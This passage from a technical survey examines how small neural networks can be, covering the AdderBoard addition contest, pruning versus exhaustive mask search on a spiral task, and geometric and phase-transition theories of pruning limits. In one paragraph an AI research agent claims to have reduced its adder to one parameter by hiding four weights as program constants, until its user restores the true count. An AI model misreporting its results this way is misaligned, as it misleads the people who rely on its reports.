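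On Circle, edge-popup found a strong ticket when it kept 50% of the weights, but it failed at the other levels. Fischer and Burkholz then modified it to gradually lower the fraction of weights kept, and it found a subnetwork with reasonable accuracy at 10%. It found no good subnetwork on either regression task.

The peak at 50% matches earlier results on image classifiers. Perhaps edge-popup finds no sparser tickets because none exist. A network has more masks that keep half its weights than masks of any other size, and if the weights are random, having more masks makes it more likely that one of them works.

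To test this, Fischer and Burkholz planted a known small solution in a random network. They made the solution by pruning VGG16 to 1% of its weights with SynFlow and training the result. Edge-popup failed to find a ticket of that size even though a working mask existed, so the failure was due to the method. They conclude that edge-popup's general difficulty with very sparse strong tickets is likely due to the algorithm too.

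The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. An ordinary random VGG16 has no planted ticket and may not contain a strong ticket at 1%. The experiment shows that edge-popup would probably miss one if it were there, so its failure at 1% is poor evidence that none exists.

### The smallest network that can add

Planted tickets test whether a method can find a small solution already in a network's weights. A 2026 contest instead tested how small a network people could build by hand and how small a network they could train.

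Papailiopoulos started the contest, AdderBoard, after asking two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Their models had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. To qualify, a model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. It must use attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input, and it must write out the answer one token at a time. The surrounding code can't do any of the addition. People may set the weights by hand or train them with any general-purpose algorithm, and the board ranks the two kinds of entry separately.

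Nobody has to prune anything. Most entrants in the trained category choose a small design and train it from random weights, so the contest measures what training can reach. (One entrant did compress a trained 311-parameter model to 275 parameters by simplifying its weight matrices.)

By 28 February 2026, an online commenter, MarcLore (2026), had noted the gap between the records for hand-set networks (36 parameters) and trained ones (311). Smaller networks soon beat both records.

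| Source of the figures | Hand-set | Trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion in February 2026 | 36 | 311 | 8.6 |
| AdderBoard in April 2026 | 10 | 62 | 6.2 |
| Smallest in separate reports | 5 | 57 | 11.4 |

The 57-parameter model in *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) answered all 10,010 test sums correctly (10,000 random and ten difficult). In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), an AI research agent designed the 5-parameter model's weights without training them. *Infinity Machine* gives the previous record for hand-set weights as 10 parameters under strict counting, with a disputed entry at 6, so the April figure had apparently stood until October.

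Zarechnev describes the gap as much smaller, at 1.43 times, because he compares his 57-parameter model with hand-set models of 36 to 40 parameters. He also says the gap is steadily shrinking, since his earlier models had 74 and 67 parameters. But he holds the hand-set size fixed, and his model is 5.7 times as large as the 10-parameter entry.

The history of the trained entries shows that a collapse point can be well above the minimum, even when several researchers find the same one. Papailiopoulos reports that several researchers saw accuracy drop sharply at about 800 parameters, and that several teams independently settled on an internal width of 7. Later models trained successfully with 57 parameters, so the minimum is smaller than that collapse point by a factor of at least 14.

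### What counts as a parameter?

These figures are counted differently from surviving sizes in pruning. AdderBoard counts unique parameters, so a value that the model uses in several places counts once. It includes learned encodings of position, which tell the model where each digit stands, but not fixed ones.

This makes a large difference to Zarechnev's model. Its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the ten digits, lie along an arc of a circle, so three parameters generate all of them. One small matrix does three jobs. The table compares the official count with the number of values the model would need if we wrote out every matrix separately.

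| Part of the model | Counted | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Digit embeddings, used for input and output | 3 | 40 |
| Projections that decide where to attend | 13 | 24 |
| Attention output | 10 | 25 |
| Matrix with three jobs | 10 | 30 |
| First feedforward layer | 10 | 10 |
| Normalisation, used three times | 5 | 15 |
| Learned positions | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed digit positions | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 57 | 180 |

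A pruning study would count nearly all of the 180, since all but a few are nonzero. The parameter counts of the hand-set entries also depend on the counting rule. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the 36-parameter model has 95 nonzero values in its matrices. The total is 36 if we ignore matrices that only copy their input, and 28 if we also reuse some of the embedding values. The count of 36 follows a rule in the comments of the model's code, *TinyAdder*, under which direct copying counts as zero parameters and sending one value to many places counts as one. Another version of the code is said to have nine parameters, but its author admits that this is pushing the rules.

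On the pruning count, the 36-parameter model's size is 95 and Zarechnev's is about 180, or 150 without the fixed positions. Training still needed 1.6 to 1.9 times as many weights, which is close to the ratio between the official counts. We can't compare the 10-parameter entry this way because the board doesn't list its number of nonzero weights. It also relies on reused values, so its lead might be much smaller on this count.

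Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets a stricter counting rule for a rival contest. The rule counts trained parameters, frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, though it still counts shared weights once. Zarechnev's model has ten frozen values that AdderBoard does not count, so it would have 67 parameters under this rule if it stored them all.

Even strict rules can leave loopholes. In a later session of Ganesan's project, the agent claimed to have reduced its adder to one parameter, but it had moved the other four weights into the program as constants. The network still did the same calculation, so Ganesan restored the count to five.

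The size of the smallest solution also depends on the architecture. Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, suggests that a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could probably add with fewer than 10 parameters. It might need only one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry. AdderBoard's rules exclude such networks, so its records bound the size of the smallest transformer allowed under those rules, and k_any may be lower.

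### Why does training stop at a larger size?

Papailiopoulos's explanation is that hand-set solutions don't need to be discoverable by gradient descent. The 36-parameter model, for example, first converts each digit into its place value by making a signal fall tenfold with every position. It then adds all the place values into one running total and writes the answer by repeatedly picking the largest digit that fits into what remains of the total. Most people instead add from right to left and carry as they go.

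This method needs no separate carrying mechanism, but a single internal value must hold an 11-digit number. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has only about seven digits of precision, so the model uses 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly anyone uses for training. The model also produces extremely large outputs, which would probably make training unstable. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* therefore expresses doubt that a transformer could feasibly learn this method, although it might learn something analogous.

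Zarechnev's model has to detect carries instead. He attributes some of its extra parameters to normalisation weights that training seems to need, and others to a richer encoding of the final carry and to less exact thresholds. These explanations are plausible, but they come from comparing different designs. A cleaner experiment would randomise the weights of a hand-set model and try to train it with the same architecture. If training failed, we would know that training was the obstacle, because the hand-set weights already show that the architecture can do the task.

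How people train a network also affects the smallest size at which it succeeds. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are rare in random sums. Zarechnev made them much more common early in training and then gradually phased them out. Before this change, about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter model learned to add. Afterwards, all three runs of a 74-parameter model did. He describes this as an improvement from 10% to 100%, but three successes are too few to establish a rate of 100%, and he lists only one successful starting seed for the 57-parameter model. (Zarechnev, who posts his code as evindor, calls the work a weekend project rather than a real scientific paper.)

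Some simplifications failed in a larger model and then worked in a smaller one. Using the same normalisation weights in three places reduced accuracy to 61.5% when the model's internal width was 6, but did no harm when it was 5. Zarechnev had to retest such changes at each new size because a failure at one size didn't predict a failure at the next. Greedy pruning has a similar problem, since removing a part can be harmful or harmless depending on what else is gone.

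A pruning method that misses a planted ticket has failed, because the ticket is present in the weights. The gap between hand-set and trained adders doesn't show the same kind of failure, because the 36-parameter adder isn't present in Zarechnev's trained model, which has a different architecture and adds in a different way. If we pruned his model without retraining and it collapsed at 150 nonzero weights, 150 might be the minimum for that model, even though another network can add with 95. A small k_any therefore doesn't show that pruning has missed a small circuit. To show that, we need to find a smaller working mask in the same trained network.

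## What does a search over subnetworks find that pruning misses?

Zhang and Papyan's spiral experiments are a fairer comparison than the adder contest, because their search and the pruning algorithms both look for masks of the same four-layer network and train the surviving weights. Every size below is therefore an upper bound on k_retrained, unless stated otherwise. The comparison does not determine k_fixed, because no mask has to work with weights fixed at their trained values.

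### The spiral and the nine pruning algorithms

The network takes a point's two coordinates and assigns the point to one of two classes. The points lie along what Zhang and Papyan call the Cubist Spiral, a spiral whose curved edges they straightened, which suits a network of ReLU units. They trained on 50,000 evenly spaced points so that any failure would come from the network's inability to fit the spiral, not from a lack of examples.

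The main experiments use a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, the same shape as the 560-weight network used earlier to illustrate layer collapse. Its 49 biases bring the total to 609 parameters. The sizes in this study count nonzero biases as well as weights.

Early runs suggested two accuracy targets, 95% and 99.5%. Networks below 95% could not draw even a rough spiral. Networks between the two targets drew most of the spiral but misclassified some small segments, and above 99.5% the spiral was essentially perfect.

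Zhang and Papyan ran 485,838 experiments in all. They tested nine pruning algorithms:

- The lottery ticket procedure uses five training runs here, each with 50 passes through the data.
- Gradual magnitude pruning (GMP) removes the smallest weights in 199 steps during a single training run.
- SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow, Iter SNIP, FORCE and ProsPr all prune before training. Iter SNIP and FORCE rescore the weights over ten rounds, and ProsPr takes three trial steps of training to compute its scores.
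- RigL starts with a sparse network and moves connections around during training while keeping their number fixed.

Each algorithm had to prune to a preset number of weights, between 15 and 65 in the main comparison. Zhang and Papyan tried three learning rates and three schedules for changing them.

### How the search works

The 560 weights allow about 10¹⁶⁸ masks, so the search first chooses how many units each layer needs, then looks for masks within those widths.

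1. Train a network for every combination of 1 to 16 units in the three hidden layers, without removing individual weights. This gives 4,096 combinations.
2. Among those that reach the target accuracy, choose the one with the fewest parameters. With a, b and c units in the hidden layers, that number is (2a + a) + (ab + b) + (bc + c) + (c + 1).
3. List the masks that fit these widths, and train each one from random starting values.
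4. Keep the smallest network that reaches the target.

For 95% accuracy, the best widths were 3, 3 and 3, which give 37 parameters. For 99.5%, they were 7, 3 and 3, which give 61.

The 3-3-3 network has 27 weights, so there are 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible masks. Two rules reduce the number to test. Every unit must keep at least one incoming and one outgoing weight, since otherwise a narrower network would do. And if two masks differ only in the order of units within a layer, the search tests only one, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what a network can compute.

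Under these rules, the first weight matrix has 8 possible masks and each of the next two has 57. The last has only one, because the output must connect to all three units. That leaves 8 × 57 × 57 × 1 = 25,992 masks, few enough to train them all. The rules also prevent dead weights, so direct and effective sparsity are the same for every mask.

### How much smaller were the networks?

The search found a network that reached 95% accuracy with 30 nonzero parameters. The lottery ticket procedure needed 44, SynFlow 51 and RigL 52. For 99.5% accuracy, the search found a network with 45, while GMP needed 61, Iter SNIP 78 and RigL 84. Among the methods that prune before training, only Iter SNIP reached 99.5% at any size tested. RigL can restore weights it has pruned, but it still needed nearly twice as many parameters as the search for both targets, so being able to restore weights is not enough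 to find networks this small.

Some of the excess parameters were useless because they were disconnected. A ProsPr network with 59 parameters had disconnected units in all three hidden layers and reached only 76.5% accuracy. A GMP network with 38 parameters also had a disconnected path, but none of its weights was small, so magnitude didn't indicate which ones were useless.

Most of the remaining excess seems to come from the number of units. The unpruned 3-3-3 network reached 95% with 37 parameters, fewer than the lottery ticket network's 44. The unpruned 7-3-3 network tied with GMP at 61 parameters. Training narrow networks without pruning would have done at least as well as all nine algorithms did at width 16. Choosing masks within those narrow widths removed another 7 parameters for the lower target and 16 for the higher one.

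Scoring weights one at a time makes it hard to remove units, because a unit in the middle layer of the 16-wide network has 16 incoming and 16 outgoing weights, and removing it means deleting all 32. If the surviving weights are scattered over many units, each of those units needs its own input, output and bias before it contributes anything.

### Why does extra width make pruning worse?

Zhang and Papyan repeated the pruning experiments at eleven widths between 3 and 256. Most of the nine methods did better at width 3 than at 16 and got worse as the network widened. SynFlow was the most robust, but all nine largely failed at width 256.

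If pruning needs more parameters at width 256 than at width 16, the whole increase is due to the algorithm, because a wide network contains every narrower one. Any mask that works at width 16 also works at width 256 if we leave the extra units disconnected, so k_retrained can't increase with width. For a target of 99.5%, k_retrained is the same at every width from 12 upwards. Zhang and Papyan found a 38-parameter network that reaches this target. A unit that does anything uses at least three parameters (one incoming weight, a bias and one outgoing weight), so a layer of 13 such units would need at least 39. The smallest network for the target therefore has at most 12 units in any layer.

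One cause is that the few weights left in a wide network rarely join into a path. Suppose pruning leaves ten randomly placed weights in each of the two middle layers. A given weight in the first of these layers connects to a given weight in the second with probability 1/w, where w is the width. The expected number of connected pairs is 10 × 10/w, which is about 6 at width 16 but only 0.4 at width 256. At least 60% of such masks at width 256 therefore have no complete path through the network. Zhang and Papyan prove more generally that, for a fixed number of randomly placed weights, the probability of having no path tends to one as the width grows. The proof applies directly to methods that start from a random mask, such as RigL. It explains the failures of the other methods less fully because they don't place weights at random.

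The failure at width 256 also occurred at an extreme sparsity of 99.95%, with only 65 of the network's 131,840 weights kept. Pruning might well have found a working network with a few thousand weights, which would be a poor estimate of the minimum but a good result for someone who wanted to save memory.

### Does a wider network also have a larger circuit?

The argument about disconnected units doesn't apply to k_fixed, because widening a network changes the weights that training produces, and the wider network may really use more of them. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested this on image classifiers between 0.1 and 5 times their usual width. They pruned each trained network by magnitude, without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5%, and called what was left the core.

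If the core were a fixed set of computations that the task requires, it would stay the same size as the network widened. It didn't. For a LeNet digit classifier, the average results were:

| Width | Weights before pruning | Fraction left | Approximate core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 |
| 2× | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 |
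| 5× | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 |

The widest network's core is about 37 times the size of the narrowest network's, even though all the networks trained to the same loss. It is also far larger than the entire narrowest network. With a ResNet on photographs, the fraction left stayed between 53% and 55% as width changed, so doubling the network roughly doubled the core.

A core of 622,000 weights is far more than digit recognition requires, since about 17,000 weights in the same architecture can do it with other values. But it might still be a fair estimate of how many weights that particular network uses. Training may spread the computation over whatever weights are available, or magnitude pruning may miss more of the small circuits in wide networks, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that magnitude pruning is unlikely to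 find the best subnetwork. They also removed the same fraction of weights from every layer, which worked badly in Biswas's traffic classifier.

They also considered the simpler explanation that the removable weights start small and stay small, so every width has the same share of them. If initial and final sizes were unrelated, the smallest 40% of weights before training and the smallest 40% afterwards would have 16% of all weights in common. In the widest LeNet, the overlap was only 3–5% in the first two layers. In the first layers of a convolutional network trained with a different optimiser (Adam), it was nearly 60%. Weights staying small might therefore be part of the explanation for the convolutional network, but not for LeNet.

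### The search missed smaller networks too

The 30 and 45 parameters in the Cubist Spiral study are only the best results of one search, and the evidence for the 45 is especially weak. The 7-3-3 widths allow 266,004,066 masks, and Zhang and Papyan tried 63,208 of them, or about one in 4,200. They skipped masks with 49 or more nonzero parameters and, for the largest weight matrix, took only the first few masks of each kind on their list. The masks they tried aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the others would work.

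Zhang and Papyan then asked whether the 45-parameter network succeeded because of lucky starting weights. They repeated the search, starting every network from that network's initial values. The best widths were now 6, 3 and 2, and the search found a network with 38 parameters and 99.7% accuracy. When they used the initial values of the 30-parameter network instead, the search found a network with widths 3, 2 and 2, 26 parameters and 96.5% accuracy. By the formula above, a full 3-2-2 network has 26 parameters, so the smallest network they found for the lower target is an ordinary narrow network with nothing pruned.

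They also helped the pruning algorithms by starting 18,954 experiments from the widths that the first search had found, 3 for the lower target and 7 for the higher one. Only two runs matched or beat the first search. SNIP reached 95.1% with 29 parameters, and GMP reached 99.7% with 40. When pruning started from the favourable initial values, at width 6, no method matched the 38-parameter network. GMP reached only 97.7% accuracy with 39 parameters, and RigL reached 99.7% with 52, of which about eight looked removable.

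| How the network was found | Parameters for 95% | Parameters for 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best pruning algorithm, width 16 | 44 | 61 |
| Best widths in the first search, nothing pruned | 37 | 61 |
| First search | 30 | 45 |
| Best pruning algorithm, given the best width | 29 | 40 |
| Second search, from favourable initial values | 26 | 38 |

Pruning's shortfall depends on which rows we compare. At width 16, the best algorithm needed about 1.6 or 1.7 times as many parameters as the best network in the table. With the right width, the difference shrinks to two or three parameters, although only two of nearly 19,000 runs did this well. The algorithms' main weakness here seems to be that they don't find the right width themselves. Even the bottom row gives only upper bounds, so the true gap is unknown.

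The search may also have missed smaller networks because it greedily fixes the widths before trying any masks. The search for the lower target never tried masks of the 4-3-3 network, because the full network has 43 parameters, more than the 37 of the full 3-3-3 network. But masks of the 4-3-3 network can have as few as 25 parameters, and one of the smaller ones might work. The search also keeps the bias of every unit in use. In the 30-parameter network, 10 of the parameters are biases, and nobody tested whether it needs all of them.

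### Why a failed mask may still be large enough

The second searches did better partly because small networks are hard to train. The first search included a full 3-2-2 network among its 4,096 combinations, but that network failed to reach 95%. It reached 95% with different starting values, so it was large enough for the task.

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) explain why this happens in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*. Training a narrow network often gets stuck at a local minimum, a set of weights where every small change raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. Adding a unit can help it escape. Suppose we replace a unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight between them. The network still computes the same function, but the copies can now move apart, and in some direction this usually lowers the loss. In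 one of their examples, a network with three hidden units got stuck while learning to imitate a network with four. After they split one of its units, it escaped and matched all four.

Any search that trains each mask at its final size can miss masks that work, because training is most likely to get stuck at that size. The first search seems to have given each mask six training runs for the lower target (two learning rates with three schedules each) and three for the higher one. If a mask trains successfully from one in ten starting points, six runs will miss it 53% of the time and three will miss it 73% of the time. These misses can only make the estimated minimum too large.

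Extra units can also make training fail. Martinelli and colleagues took four-unit networks whose starting values were known to lead to a perfect solution and added a fifth unit with random values. Only about 65% of the larger networks succeeded. The other units in a large network may therefore prevent a good small subnetwork from developing, in which case pruning the trained network won't recover it.

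### What the small networks compute

A network with only 30 or 45 parameters is small enough to draw in full, and Zhang and Papyan built a tool that plots every unit's output over the plane. The early layers mostly pick out edges of the spiral. A ReLU unit that takes the two coordinates as input is zero on one side of a straight line and rises steadily on the other, so each of these units marks one edge. Later units combine the edges into polygons. The last layers subtract polygons from one another, leaving roughly the spiral. Units also take input from only some of the units in the previous layer, so we can trace which edges make up which polygon.

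The pictures helped Zhang and Papyan find parts that did little. In the 30-parameter network, one unit in the second layer and one in the third could be removed with little effect on the output. In the 45-parameter network, removing a unit from the third layer would leave 42 parameters. If accuracy stays above the target after these deletions, the networks, though small enough to read, are not subset-minimal and so not the smallest possible.

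Deleting the spare unit wouldn't have led to the best network either. It would have changed the widths from 7-3-3 to 7-3-2, but the best network, with 38 parameters, has widths 6-3-2 and came from a separate training run.

### Can an algorithm do better without trying every mask?

Zhang and Papyan expect pruning to find the sparsest network partly because of results for linear models. If the output is a weighted sum of known inputs and few enough of the true weights are nonzero, fast algorithms provably find those weights. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) extends this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

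They first turn the network into a linear model. A ReLU unit is switched on for some training examples and off for the others, and once we know which, its output on those examples is linear in its weights. They therefore list the possible on-off patterns and give each one its own block of weights. If A is the resulting table of inputs, w the list of weights and y the list of target outputs, the task is to find a w with few nonzero entries for which Aw = y. Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, repeats two steps:

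1. Move w a small distance in the direction that reduces the squared error, which gives w − ηAᵀ(Aw − y), where η sets the size of the step.
2. Keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.

A weight that drops out in one round can return in the next, as in ELSA. If the algorithm starts from zero, large trained weights that cancel don't affect its choices. In the earlier example, y = 5h₁ − 5h₂ + h₃, neither h₁ nor h₂ is correlated with y, so the first step changes only the weight on h₃, which is the correct choice.

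Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci prove that the algorithm recovers the weights of a planted sparse network with high probability when the inputs are random draws from a normal distribution. The proof also requires that each unit in the planted network be on for a reasonable share of the examples, that no two units be on for nearly the same examples, and that the algorithm keep more weights than the planted network has.

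In small experiments on planted networks, handwritten digits and image fitting, the algorithm was competitive with iterative magnitude pruning and often beat it, while using less memory. Some of these networks had three layers or several outputs, which the proof doesn't cover. The results suggest that part of pruning's shortfall is avoidable without an enormous search. But Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci did not try the Cubist Spiral, whose network has four layers, and no direct replication of that study seems to have appeared. We don't yet know whether hard thresholding would find 26 or 38 parameters there.

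### How far does a toy task carry?

Zhang and Papyan argue that an algorithm that fails on a simple task is unlikely to succeed on a harder one, although they accept that their findings may not extend to larger models. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a collapse point equals the minimum. Theirs is stronger than the planted tickets in one respect, because the small solutions came from ordinary training, starting from random weights, rather than being hidden or designed by hand.

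The size of the gap is much less likely to carry over to large networks. In a network of 30 parameters, one unnecessary unit accounts for at least a tenth of the total. A large network has room for many different masks that work about equally well, so missing the best one may make relatively little difference. It also has far more units that a method could fail to remove, which might make the gap larger. We can't tell from the spiral which effect is larger.

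Searching a realistic network in the same way would take far too much computation. Zhang and Papyan were able to judge each mask by its accuracy after training, and a test that needs less computation may not be informative. Farahani (2024), in *Random Search as a Baseline for Sparse Neural Network Architecture Search*, searched for subnetworks of a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, by removing random sets of units and scoring each subnetwork before training. Each of the five rounds tested 100 candidates and carried the best one forward. The search found subnetworks that scored better than others before training, but after training they were no more accurate than randomly chosen subnetworks of the same sparsity, at both 20% and 80%.

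This doesn't show that all masks of a given size are equally good in a large network. Farahani tried about 500 candidates at a time, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and trained only the one that scored best. The scores before training may have correlated only weakly with accuracy after training. Frankle and colleagues got a similar result when they shuffled masks from methods that prune before training, but shuffling masks from trained networks reduced accuracy. So which weights survive can matter in image classifiers too, and a search that scored masks by their accuracy after training might still find smaller ones.

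## Do theories of a sharp threshold make the collapse point a property of the network?

Nobody can find the smallest working mask of a realistic network by training every mask, but a theorem could make that search unnecessary. If it ruled out every mask below a certain size, and pruning collapsed at exactly that size, the collapse point would be the size of the smallest working mask. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* comes closest to this, deriving a limit for one-shot pruning from a network's trained weights and the shape of the loss around them. In eight experiments, the predicted limit was within about half a percentage point of the measured one. Two papers from 2026 offer a different argument that the collapse point is a property of the network. They treat collapse as a phase transition, like water freezing at a definite temperature.

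### A limit from geometry

A network's D weights define a point in D-dimensional space. Let w* be the trained weights. The loss sublevel set contains every point where the loss L is at most L(w*) + ε, and these are the weight settings that count as working. A mask that keeps k weights sets the other D − k to zero, which restricts the network to a k-dimensional subspace. The mask can work only if this subspace intersects the sublevel set.

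Whether two sets meet depends largely on their dimensions. In ordinary three-dimensional space, two planes through the origin always share at least a line, because 2 + 2 is more than 3. Two random lines through the origin share only the origin, because 1 + 1 is less than 3. A result from convex geometry, the approximate kinematic formula, extends this to cones, which are sets made of rays from one point. It replaces the ordinary dimension with the statistical dimension,

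δ(C) = E‖Π_C(g)‖².

Here g is a list of D random numbers from a standard normal distribution, Π_C(g) is the point of the cone C nearest to g, and E is the average over all g. For a flat subspace of k dimensions, δ is k, and for a wider cone it is larger. A randomly oriented subspace of k dimensions almost certainly misses the cone if δ(C) + k is well below D, and almost certainly meets it if the sum is well above D. In a space with millions of dimensions, this switch is very abrupt, so the theory predicts a sharp threshold.

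To apply this to pruning, draw a ray from the pruned network to every point of the sublevel set. The rays form a cone, and its statistical dimension depends on how far away the sublevel set is and how large it is. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so the sublevel set is an ellipsoid. Its radius in direction i is r_i = √(2ε/λ_i), where λ_i is the curvature of the loss in that direction (an eigenvalue of the Hessian). Let R be the distance between the trained and the pruned network, which is the square root of the sum of the squared removed weights. The smallest fraction of weights that can remain is then about

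(1/D) · Σ_i R² / (R² + r_i²).

A direction adds almost nothing to the sum if the ellipsoid is long in that direction compared with R, and almost 1 if it is short. The limit therefore requires roughly one surviving weight for each steep direction.

Take an invented network with 1,000 weights, where the radius is 10 in 980 directions and 0.1 in the other 20. If R is 1, about 30 weights must remain. If the removed weights were twice as large, R would be 2 and the number would rise to 58. Making the loss four times as sharp in every direction would have the same effect, since it halves every radius. Smaller weights and a flatter loss therefore both allow more pruning. The formula also favours magnitude pruning, because removing the smallest weights gives the smallest R. (R grows as pruning removes more weights, so the limit is the size at which the number of weights kept equals the number that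 the formula requires.)

The argument so far shows only when a mask must fail. To show when one must succeed, the paper applies the same geometry to the removed weights alone, with the kept weights fixed. If the removed weights are tiny, the two bounds almost coincide. They were at most 0.27 percentage points apart in the eight experiments, so the theory predicts that a working mask exists just above the limit and that none exists just below it.

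### How well does the prediction fit?

The networks were trained with L1 regularisation, which leaves most weights close to zero, and then pruned by magnitude in one shot, with no further training. The table shows the percentage of weights kept at the predicted and measured limits.

| Network | Images | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Dense, 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
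| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet | 2.6 | 2.9 |

This is impressive for a formula that uses no pruning results. The differences are larger in relative terms. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, for example, needed about a third more weights than predicted. In the first three rows, pruning also went slightly below the limit, which was supposed to be impossible. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but the formula is still an approximation.

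It relies on three main assumptions. The network must be at a minimum of the loss, the loss must stay quadratic all the way to the pruned network, and the mask's subspace must behave like the randomly oriented one in the theorem. The third assumption matters most for the search for small circuits, because a real mask's subspace lies along the coordinate axes and may line up with the ellipsoid in a way that a random one wouldn't.

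In the network y = 5h₁ − 5h₂ + h₃, the first two units are identical, so removing both moves the weights in a direction where the loss is flat. Suppose we put 1,000 independent copies of this network side by side, with 3,000 weights in total. One direction in three is flat, so for a small tolerance the formula requires two thirds of the weights to remain. But keeping only h₃ in each copy leaves one third of the weights and doesn't change the output. The formula therefore rules out only those smaller masks whose directions are no better than random.

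Training with an L1 penalty would shrink such cancelling pairs, so they may be rare in the networks in the table. But the limits measured on those networks come only from magnitude pruning. Their agreement with the formula shows that it can predict where magnitude pruning fails on these networks, but the experiments didn't include a search for smaller masks, so we can't conclude that every other mask fails there too.

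### How training moves the limit

The formula depends on the sizes of the trained weights and the curvature around them, so another training run could give a different limit. The change is probably small if only the random starting values differ. The paper compared the distributions of trained weights from independent starts and found average total variation distances between 0.01 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

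Changing the training method has a much larger effect. The same paper compares L1 training followed by magnitude pruning with published results for other methods. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which is 91.4% for the ordinary unpruned network.

| Method | 60% sparsity | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 85.2 | 54.0 | 11.8 | – |
| Combinatorial Brain Surgeon | 88.9 | 51.3 | 13.7 | – |
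| CHITA | 90.8 | 88.7 | 79.3 | – |
| EWR | 92.0 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 81.3 |
| L1 training, then magnitude | 91.1 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 86.2 |

The first and last rows both use magnitude pruning. The highest sparsity shown that keeps at least 90% of the unpruned accuracy is 60% for the ordinary network and 95% for the one trained with an L1 penalty. The theory predicts a shift in this direction, because the penalty makes the removed weights smaller. So the limit is a property of a particular set of trained weights, not of the architecture or the task. The other rows show that the limit also depends on the pruning method, though some of these methods adjust the surviving weights too.

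The limit also applies to only a single round of pruning, because retraining changes the weights and therefore the limit. When the paper applied the formula to successive rounds of iterative pruning, the minimum fraction of weights to keep rose with each round. This fits the practice of making smaller cuts in later rounds.

### Identical functions with different collapse points

Even two networks that compute the same function can collapse at different sparsities. In a network of ReLU units, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. The same masks work before and after this rescaling, so k_fixed stays the same, and k_retrained also stays the same because it depends only on the architecture and the task. But the order of the weights by magnitude changes, so magnitude pruning may produce a different mask.

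Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They compared pruning by magnitude with pruning by a path score, which is essentially SynFlow's score applied once to a trained network. After pruning, they rewound and retrained the surviving weights. The two methods gave the same accuracy at sparsities between 10% and 80%. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, the path score produced the same mask, but magnitude pruning produced a different one and its accuracy dropped sharply.

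If the collapse point under magnitude pruning moves while both minima stay fixed, it can't equal the same minimum in both versions of the network. The statistical-dimension limit can also move when units are rescaled. Rescaling changes the weights and the curvature in opposite directions, but these changes don't generally cancel in the formula, because it combines all the removed weights into one distance R. Ordinary training doesn't rescale units at random, so the problem may be mild in practice.

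### Collapse as a phase transition

The accounts from statistical physics start with percolation, the study of how networks fall apart. Suppose that we keep a random fraction p of the nodes in a very large network. If p is below a critical point p_c, the surviving nodes form only small, separate clusters. Above p_c, one giant cluster contains a share of all the nodes that grows as

S ∝ (p − p_c)^β.

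The change happens at the critical point p_c. The critical exponent β describes how abruptly the giant cluster grows near that point, and a smaller β means more abrupt growth. Very different systems can have the same exponents, and physicists put such systems in one universality class.

In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) looked for this pattern in a four-layer dense network and a five-layer convolutional one. They trained both on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), then removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, fine-tuning after each one. They could remove up to 98% of the weights with little loss of performance. The dense network collapsed with fewer than 1% of its weights left when trained on MNIST and with about 1.2% left when trained on KMNIST, so the collapse point depended on the task.

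Near the collapse, they fitted accuracy to (p − p_c)^μ, where p is now the fraction of weights kept. They fitted a similar law to the prediction entropy, −Σ f_i log f_i, where f_i is the share of test images that the network assigns to class i. This entropy is high when the network uses all ten classes equally and zero when it assigns every image to one class. The accuracy and entropy exponents were qualitatively consistent with each other, although random fluctuations prevented a reliable estimate for the dense network on KMNIST. The surviving weights also changed most near the collapse, especially in the last layer.

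Pesce and colleagues suggest that these networks share a universality class "under the present pruning protocol", the only one for which they fitted the laws. Without fine-tuning, performance fell quickly, which hid the critical behaviour. They also compared training on three structures: the original network, a random selection of weights, and a shuffled version of the pruned network in which each unit kept its number of connections. The shuffled network could learn, though less well than the original. The random one had the same number of weights but couldn't be trained, so random removal had already failed at a size where a better choice of connections still worked.

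### Three phases in networks with random removal

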